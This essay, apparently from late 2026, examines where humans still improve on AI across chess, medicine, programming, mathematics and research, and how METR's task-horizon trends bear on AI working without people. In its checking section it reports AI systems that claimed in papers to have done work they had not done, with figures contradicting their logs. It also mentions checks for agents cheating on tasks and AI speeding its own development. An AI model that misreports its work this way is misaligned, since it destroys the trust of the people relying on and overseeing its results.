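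That last game was a draw, after 119 moves. The win came before engines based on neural networks became widespread, and Edwards considers this timing very important. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, also from 2023, he writes that everything has changed since those engines arrived, and that long manoeuvring may be people's main remaining hope. He also blames the Russian team's poor result in the correspondence Olympiad mainly on sanctions that cut its players off from powerful computers. If he is right, hardware now affects results more than human planning does.

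His case has some merit. He rejects the idea that anyone running Stockfish on a laptop could draw with correspondence players, and he challenges those who believe it to prove it. He also warns players against favourite openings that engines have shown to be weak, which suggests that a person can still lose a game by guiding the engine badly, though it is harder to find recent evidence of people winning through good guidance.

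### How far chess is a guide to other work

Chess has fixed rules, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Krakowski and colleagues note that firms, by contrast, have conflicting goals, that people renegotiate or break the rules, and that there may be little past data to learn from. In their example, perfumers kept a role alongside data scientists because machines could not smell a fragrance or predict the emotions it would cause. In chess, one player's gain is also another's loss. When every player gets the same engine, the improvement cancels out in the results, but two hospitals that buy the same software can both treat their patients better. People may therefore remain useful for longer in open-ended work than they did in chess, though we can't tell from chess how much longer.

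People still play chess against each other because tournaments ban engines. The word "freestyle", once used for chess played with computer help, now refers to a game in which the pieces start in shuffled positions and players get no such help. Magnus Carlsen won its first official world championship in 2026, after winning one game from what FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, called a dead lost position. Such recoveries are rare in games between engines. The Spectator's columnist found correspondence chess too rarefied to enjoy, but the people who play it seem to disagree. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) records 221 entrants in the preliminary round of the 2026 correspondence world championship, up from 180 the year before.

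## Where do people still improve on AI working alone?

People, AI and human-AI teams rarely do the same job under the same rules, except in chess. A hospital or software company mostly wants to know whether AI will make its staff better or faster, so researchers compare staff with and without AI and seldom test the AI alone.

### Doctors

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would interpret X-rays and other scans better than these doctors within five years, though he said it might take ten.

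Nine years after Hinton's prediction about radiologists, American hospitals couldn't find enough of them. Mousa (2025) reports in *The algorithm will see you now* that training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year, while vacancy rates were higher than ever. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had got the timing wrong but not the direction.

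Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, so hospitals could need more of them even if AI read every scan better than they do. Hinton's advice to trainees was plainly bad, but the job figures can't show whether radiologists still improve on AI's reading of scans.

The breast-screening trial that Heydari cites, a Swedish study called MASAI, comes closer to answering that question. It enrolled more than 100,000 women and split them into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system scored each image for risk, one radiologist read it, and a second read only those with the highest scores. In the final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group had a cancer that came to light between screening rounds, after an apparently clear mammogram, compared with 1.76 in the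 other group. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. But a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial didn't test how well AI would do alone.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone. They gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4, then a leading model, alongside their usual reference works. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, working from a carefully written prompt, scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. It also scored far higher than the doctors who used it.

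Laypeople did worse still in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek help. AI models given the same descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who looked things up however they liked. Those using the models often left out details the model needed, or missed the right answer among its suggestions.

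In both experiments, though, the AI had some human help even when it was working "alone", because a doctor had already chosen the relevant facts about the patient and written them down in order. With a real patient, someone has to ask questions to get those facts, and the models Bean and colleagues tested were poor at drawing them out of people. Both teams used models that were well over two years old by the end of 2026. Newer models may be better at this, but a high score on written cases is not evidence that they are.

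### Programmers

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has run two trials with experienced programmers. In each, the programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The first trial ran from February to June 2025, and the second began that August.

| Programmers | Change in time per task when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
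|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten programmers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI slowed down the programmers in METR's trials in early 2025 and probably sped them up by the end of the year, though the confidence intervals for both later estimates include no effect. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that would have shown it. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it, and another compared working without AI to walking across a city when used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation. Some programmers were running several AI agents at once and couldn't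 say how long any one task had taken. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the method is now unreliable.

Neither trial tested AI working alone. Medical researchers usually leave that condition out. Programming researchers are starting to have trouble testing people working alone, because programmers increasingly refuse to work without AI.

Without a trial, the evidence consists of opinions and estimates. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had made their work about three times as fast but had raised its value by less, a median of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how far programmers' impressions had differed from measured times in the past. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, examined the changes people made to the public code for OpenAI's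 programming agent, Codex. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's work would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models made those estimates, so they are rough, but they suggest that some people now direct much more work than they could do themselves.

According to METR, about 4% of changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, came from a single product, Anthropic's Claude Code, in early 2026. This figure measures how much code the AI wrote, not how much the programmer contributed. The programmer may have decided what to write, rejected several drafts and rewritten another, or may have done almost nothing.

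*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. The 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used AI to program. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, running Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. The same assistant also attempted 450 versions of the tasks without human help. People had an hour per task, and a solution had to meet every test to pass.

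| Difficulty | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7% | 1.3% | 43.3% | +7 points |
| Medium | 13.3% | 0.7% | 26.7% | +13 points |
| Hard | 6.7% | 0% | 23.3% | +17 points |
| All | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% | +12 points |

These are small numbers. Of 90 attempts in each condition, people passed 17 alone and 28 with AI. On the hard tasks, they passed two alone and seven with AI. Still, synergy was positive at every difficulty level and rose with difficulty.

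The AI scored so badly because Luo and colleagues picked tasks that it failed. They kept a task only if their main model solved at most one version in 20 and no other leading model solved more than one in ten. They included tedious work so that people would struggle without help, and they made the tasks hard for AI by using vague requirements, diagrams and old code with little documentation. The result shows that when AI fails at a job for those reasons, a person can often help it succeed, but it doesn't show how common such jobs are. Luo and colleagues say that the need for a person depends on the model, and they tested the models available in July 2025.

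The AI also looks more capable under a more lenient measure, the share of tests passed. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 19% by itself and 30% when a researcher fixed procedural failures without advising on the solution. People scored 34% alone and 50% with AI. Just over half of the people who worked with AI said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that it had proposed, so the strategy did not always come from the person.

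### Mathematicians

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

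Alpöge's own account is the main evidence for who did what. He and Claude worked on the problem from 6 October to 16 November, and CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that he set the direction while Claude did much of the technical work. The argument uses a long chain of steps called theta lifts, and Claude came up with the chain's length, which was a key choice. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

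After graduating in 2014, he told CNN Türk that solving this problem was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. So he chose the problem and steered the search, and he knew enough to recognise a promising approach when Claude suggested one. His share of the work shrank over time.

Nobody can check the proof by reading it. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each logical step, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments. His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People in the Lean community ran the files through several independent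 programs and confirmed that the statement they proved was the Riemann hypothesis, with no extra assumptions. Confirming the statement matters because a computer can certify a flawless proof of the wrong one.

Hindustan Times reports that many mathematicians regard the result as "centaur science", meaning a discovery that neither the person nor the machine could have made alone. They may be right, but nobody has reported giving Claude the same problem without Alpöge. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians were still working through in November, according to Understanding AI. If it holds up, it would show that a person could prove the hypothesis without AI.

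Two further results followed on 2 December. Anthropic posted a five-page answer to the invariant subspace problem, a question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces that mathematicians had argued over for decades. The paper gives a counterexample and names Claude as its author. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument and the company's researchers then confirmed it. People seem to have done little here beyond setting the question and checking the answer.

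Google DeepMind's result of the same day needed more from a person. Radar Digital reported that month that the mathematician Carlo Pagano had guided a team of AI agents to a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of certain objects in number theory. Computers checked the main theorems. Neither company published a comparison with a person working alone, and only the Cohen–Lenstra work could have counted as a person and AI working together in such a comparison. The three cases came within two weeks of each other, and the human steering ranged from weeks of work by a mathematician to almost none. All three problems were famous and already precisely stated.

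### Researchers

Stating the problem is part of what researchers call taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divide taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. They fixed the problems in advance and tested the other two skills on eight tasks typical of AI development, such as choosing a model's training data.

In each task, a "Researcher" decided which experiments to run, and a "Coder", always the Claude model Opus 4.8, wrote the programs and ran them on a single powerful chip for up to 40 hours. The Researcher was either an AI or one of 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each AI needed to match the best expert attempt at each task. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Runs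 cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 as the Researcher and $9,123 with an expert. Frontier models' efficiency on these tasks had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

The experts also had the AI Coder, so the two sides differed only in whether a person or an AI decided what to try next, and the AI decided better. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test an expert and Opus 5.5 deciding together, so their experiment can't rule out synergy. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. An expert who only asked whether gains were real might have improved the model's work, though the improvement would have to be worth a good part of $9,000.

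Neither the models nor the experts showed much originality here, though people often name it as the human contribution to research. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. Some followed a known recipe, and others combined known parts or altered one. None of the models' or experts' submissions contained a new idea. The experts combined existing parts in 72% of cases and altered one in 8%.

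The models had more trouble with unclear goals. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the Researcher knew only that someone would score the work. Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 lost a similar proportion. With four tasks this could be chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so the true gap is probably smaller. But real research looks more like the version with hidden scoring.

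*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a skill that TasteVal leaves out, choosing what to work on. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals that an AI had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. AI models were then shown 92 pairs of proposals and had to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. The paper used only pairs on which a researcher had been confident and the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart out of five. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for chance. Most models' results could not be distinguished from chance.

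Later models did no better, even though AI has improved quickly in other areas. That November, Wang (2026) reran the test on three newer models and found two near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

The two tests are weak evidence that people judge research better than AI does. Jaffe and Sherburn scored experiments by their results, whereas Baig and colleagues scored preferences by whether other people shared them, and nobody has carried out the rival proposals to see who was right. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and the models had no such discussion. Fable 5 also reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, so part of its difficulty was that it gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered the question it started from. Neither test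 measured a researcher and an AI choosing together.

### What people still contribute

People clearly no longer improve on AI at calculation by known methods, even on research-level problems. Physicists gave AI models 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a world-class expert nearly a day, and GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3 each, according to the Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). People's advantage in designing experiments to improve a fixed, measurable score is also disappearing. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception, all of which public benchmarks already measured. The best methods greatly reduced them.

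People had decided that those ten mattered. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls such work "number-go-up tasks" and argues that researchers can hand it to AI while they decide which numbers are worth raising. Choosing what to work on is the most plausible remaining human role, but how much a person contributes by choosing varies a lot. Someone who sets an AI to work on the Riemann hypothesis is picking from a list every mathematician knows, and an AI could pick from it too. Someone who notices a question nobody has asked contributes much more. There is little evidence yet on whether AI can do that as well, and none of the experiments above tested it.

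People also still help when nobody has clearly stated the goal. Vague requirements were one of the ways Luo and colleagues defeated their AI, and newer models still have some trouble with them. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. Users have an advantage here because the goal is in their own heads. They can keep that advantage even if AI becomes better at every task they could describe, although an AI that asked good questions would need less and less of their time.

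In mathematics, Lean now checks proofs, and people check only that the statement being proved is the right one. In other fields, people still need to check more of AI's work. Inc. Russia describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems worked alone on 15 open scientific problems and wrote 135 papers. About 114 of them failed an integrity check, most often because the AI reported doing things it hadn't done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the AI's own logs.

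But another AI, GPT-6 Astra, judged those papers first. Scientists who reviewed its verdicts always agreed with it on the direction of the research, and about two-thirds of the time on scientific quality. People aren't reliable checkers either. In the physics test, the researchers at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers as wrong, then consulted experts and found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. Unreliable checkers can still help, as the estate agent did, if their mistakes differ from the AI's.

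The remaining human role is responsibility, which a person can take without improving the result. Alpöge put his name to a proof that he can't fully explain, and the mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that he had released it in that state, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Fields Medalist Terence Tao was milder, noting that there was at least a human author to consult. That is fair, but an author who has to ask Claude for the answer is less useful than one who knows it.

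In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) drew on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies and found that people using AI still need to know enough about the subject to question its output. They also warn that workers can use AI to produce impressive documents that contain errors or that the workers don't understand. Making a named person responsible for the work gives that person a reason to check it. Armstrong and Shah suggest that employers also insert errors at random and reward the workers who catch them.

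## Do capability trends point to AI working without people?

Experiments with people and AI soon go out of date because AI companies replace the models within months. Suleyman's argument is about where AI is heading, but the growth figures he gave Harris were for computation. METR's time horizon is more relevant to his argument. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

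### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. An AI agent then tries each task six times with much the same instructions and tools, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

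For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off, the probability of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

When t equals h, the probability is 50% for any value of k. METR also reports the task length at which the probability is 80%.

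OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts would have completed at most about two-thirds of the tasks. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed.

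### The trend so far, and where it leads

In March 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured was about an hour, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

| METR's estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
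|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | About 3 times |
| Early 2026, revised tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | About 7 times |
| Early 2026, revised tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | About 17 times |
| November 2026 | Recent public models | About 3.6 months | About 10 times |

A rise from one hour to 27 hours over 20 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is slightly slower than METR's latest figure, although the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

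If the growth continues, AI would reach tasks that take a person a year of full-time work, or about 2,000 hours, after 6.2 more doublings from 27 hours (log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2).

| Length of task | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

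Counting from November 2026, the AI would be able to complete a year-long task in September 2028 at the current pace or in mid-2030 at the old one. Halving the speed of progress would delay that milestone by less than two years. The small difference supports Suleyman's refusal to argue about dates, provided that growth continues and METR's tasks resemble the work people do.

METR says that even an 8-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. It measures task length by timing people who, like new hires, don't know the project and so work more slowly than employees who do. Most of its tasks are software tasks, and most jobs involve other people and have goals that a program can't score.

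### Is succeeding half the time enough?

METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 put the model's 50% horizon, the length of task in human working time that it completes half the time, at around 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that half the time is a low bar and that unreliability is the main problem with generative AI. The model's 80% horizon was only four hours.

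Those two figures determine the whole curve. The task length falls to a quarter as the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so k equals 1. The curve then implies a 95% chance of success on tasks of about 50 minutes and a 99% chance only on tasks of about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

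METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. If so, requiring more reliability only moves the forecast to a later date. The 80% horizon is two doublings behind the 50% one, or about seven months at the current pace, and the 99% horizon is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years. But these estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape as models improve, and evidence from inside the AI companies casts doubt on that.

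### Does real work follow the same trend?

METR's tasks are easier than real work in ways METR itself has listed. Nathan Witkin recounts in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few have penalties for mistakes or limits on resources. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

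That goes too far, because OpenAI has since measured its agents on its own researchers' tasks, and they improved there too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives these estimates for tasks that the agents did by themselves:

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could handle at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. But they still failed more than half of the 2-to-4-hour tasks, far short of the horizons of 16 hours and more that METR measured that year. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code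 that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam applies a higher standard, 80% success, to the same companies. He estimates that AI models meet it on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam accepts that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. His more serious point is that the gap is widening, because the length of tasks on which OpenAI's models reach 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

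Both findings can be true. The agents may have improved a lot on long tasks that they usually fail, and only a little on short ones that they usually complete. Then the 50% horizon would rise much faster than the 80% horizon, and METR's expectation that the two move together would be wrong where it matters most. Five months of data from one company can't show whether this happened, partly because researchers probably give better agents harder work.

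The kind of task matters as well as its length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models on millions of attempts. In November METR added tasks that can't be scored automatically. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

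Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving at such tasks. METR has also found exponential trends in fields outside software, starting from different levels, and expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field where horizons are a hundredth as long as in software would be about 6.6 doublings behind, which is about two years at the current pace or nearly four at the old one. This is a reasonable reply, but it works only if horizons in the trailing fields double as fast as they do in software.

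### Can METR still measure the horizon?

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set it introduced in early 2026 would take a person eight hours or more. People had been timed on five of those 31, and METR estimated the times for the rest. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the results reveal little about where its limit is. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

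METR's time horizons are less certain than the rate at which they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, that would move the forecast by only about four months. A different bias could matter more. If METR happened to time stronger professionals on its harder tasks, the doubling time itself would be wrong, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

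METR's new tasks have raised the limit on what it can measure, but AI will reach the new limit too. Timing someone on a year-long task takes a year. If AI can do such tasks 22 months from now, METR would have to start timing people soon to have a comparison.

### Growth needs inputs

Exponential growth can't last long if its inputs stop growing, and the input Suleyman stressed is computing power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. It was doubling every nine months, compared with every 4.6 months in 2023.

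Over the same period, by contrast, the doubling time for task length fell from seven months to 3.6. One explanation is that developers shifted computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. A company can increase its reinforcement learning computation fifty-fold by raising it from 1% of its training computation to 50%, but it can only do that once. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that if this shift is the cause and it stops soon, it will have put progress less than a year ahead of the older trend.

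In early 2026, when time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, *METR Time Horizons* used this idea to forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. In November 2026, METR still found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. The slowdown had not yet arrived, but the forecast runs through the end of 2027.

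Some forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts made on 14 January 2026 for the year's progress in software engineering had proved "much too conservative" within weeks.

The slower growth in chip sales could still hold back AI progress. If growth in task length slowed in the same proportion, the doubling time would go from 3.6 months back to about seven, and AI would reach year-long tasks in 43 months instead of 22.

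### AI as an input to its own development

Chips and researchers are no longer the only inputs to AI progress. If AI does part of the research that improves AI, each improvement can help produce the next, and capabilities could keep growing, or grow faster, even while chip sales slow.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI research and development had sped up at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI's help caused most of the increase, perhaps 80%, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its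 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, though it had changed its mind on this several times.

The public evidence is weaker than the conclusion requires. It is mainly an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included every developer's models, it got 1.4. The difference may arise partly because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than theirs. Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, after allowing for the one-off gain from an unusually large training run. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement,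 in which AI builds better AI. METR found other evidence more persuasive than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying it could help competitors go faster. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people at Anthropic who used its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Even by METR's estimate, the company's progress only doubled. Staff may have overestimated the gain, as programmers did in METR's first trial, or AI may be speeding up work that wasn't holding the research back.

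An earlier METR test suggests that AI was much better at small research jobs than at large ones. In July 2026 METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The best models were better value than people only on budgets of up to about $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and two older models made no real progress. Opus 5.5, which used computation more efficiently than experts in TasteVal, came out after this test.

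OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, its models' pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. According to Pachocki's (2026) *Perplexity and Intelligence* and press reports of it, the loss on OpenAI's own test text was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for the latest models. Raising e to minus the loss gives a typical value of q, which has therefore risen from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

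Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Developers normally expect the decline to slow, since each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger increase in computation.

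This is better evidence against a slowdown than for AI speeding itself up. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computation and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that its test text is small. On its own, the loss is also a poor guide to ability. It hardly changed in the three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, although later stages of training made the models far more capable.

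### What longer tasks mean for the person in the loop

METR's trend shows how often AI would need a person, but not whether a person could still improve the result. If a person sets each task and checks each result, 2,000 hours of work requires 2,000 rounds of instructions and checks when tasks last an hour, 74 when they last 27 hours, and one when they last a working year. As tasks get longer, the person moves from taking part in the work towards supervising it, and has less and less to do between the start and end of each task.

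This can happen well before AI becomes reliable. Suppose a task would take a person t hours, the AI succeeds with probability p, and explaining the task and checking the result take c hours. If the person redoes every failure by hand, delegating takes c + (1 − p)t hours on average, which saves time whenever c is less than p × t. For a 27-hour task with a 50% chance of success, delegating saves time as long as explaining and checking take less than 13.5 hours. If they take three hours, delegating takes 16.5 hours on average instead of 27. So succeeding half the time is enough to change what a software engineer does all day, though Marcus is right that it falls far short of replacing one.

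Removing the person is harder, because someone has to know which half failed. In programming and mathematics, a test suite or proof checker can often detect failures, and the AI can try again without anyone's help. METR's trend therefore gives good reason to expect AI to do long tasks of that kind without people. It gives much less reason to expect this where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, or where people disagree about what a good result is. In those cases, c may stay high however long the tasks become.

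Anthropic, the company with the fastest measured progress, still relied on people throughout its research in 2026. METR was told that AI had sped up the company's work mainly by assisting researchers. But the share of research work that Claude did from start to finish, with people still supervising, rose from almost none early in the year to about a quarter by August, Rodriguez reports.

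## Will it take five years, fifteen or thirty?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI companies, or anyone else, could stop relying on people, partly because they are predicting different events. Accountancy shows how far apart these events can be. AI might reconcile a company's books as well as an expert if someone supplies all the records and explains what the result should look like. Doing the whole job would also mean noticing that an invoice is missing and getting it from a reluctant client. Once AI can do that, a firm may still take years to let it, perhaps because clients object. Even if every firm used AI to do its accounts, a good accountant might still be able to improve them. Suleyman claims that eventually nobody could improve on AI's work, in accountancy or any other field.

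By the end of 2026, AI had matched experts on many well-specified tasks in programming and mathematics. Most forecasts are about when AI could do whole jobs or how long firms will take to use it that way.

### Suleyman's own dates

Suleyman has given several timescales since he asked Harris to think about thirty years. According to *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), he thought that people might not need to work "within our lifetimes" and that AI pursuing its own aims would become a real concern in eight to twelve years. Daniel reports that in January 2024 Suleyman said AI would augment people for a couple of decades and called its effect after that "an open question".

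He then shortened his forecasts. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Marina Mogilko that human-level performance at most tasks was "quite likely in the next five years", though he wouldn't say all knowledge tasks, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025). Three months later he told the Financial Times that AI would reach "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027 at the latest.

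Many people took Suleyman's Financial Times remark as a forecast about jobs. Michael Davis, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), summarises it as saying that AI will completely absorb white-collar jobs in 12 to 18 months, but the words he quotes are about tasks. Davis also notes that Suleyman had in mind fairly routine computer work, such as filling in spreadsheets, and expected doctors to spend their time on patient care instead of losing their jobs. This fits Okemwa's report that Suleyman denied forecasting the end of white-collar jobs. But Suleyman had named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers, who do much of their work at a computer, so the misreading is understandable.

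He could believe without contradiction that AI will match people at most professional tasks in 2027 and that it will keep augmenting them into the 2040s. But his forecast for tasks changed from "most" within five years to "most, if not all" within 18 months. He was running a company's AI division when he made both forecasts.

### The case for a few years

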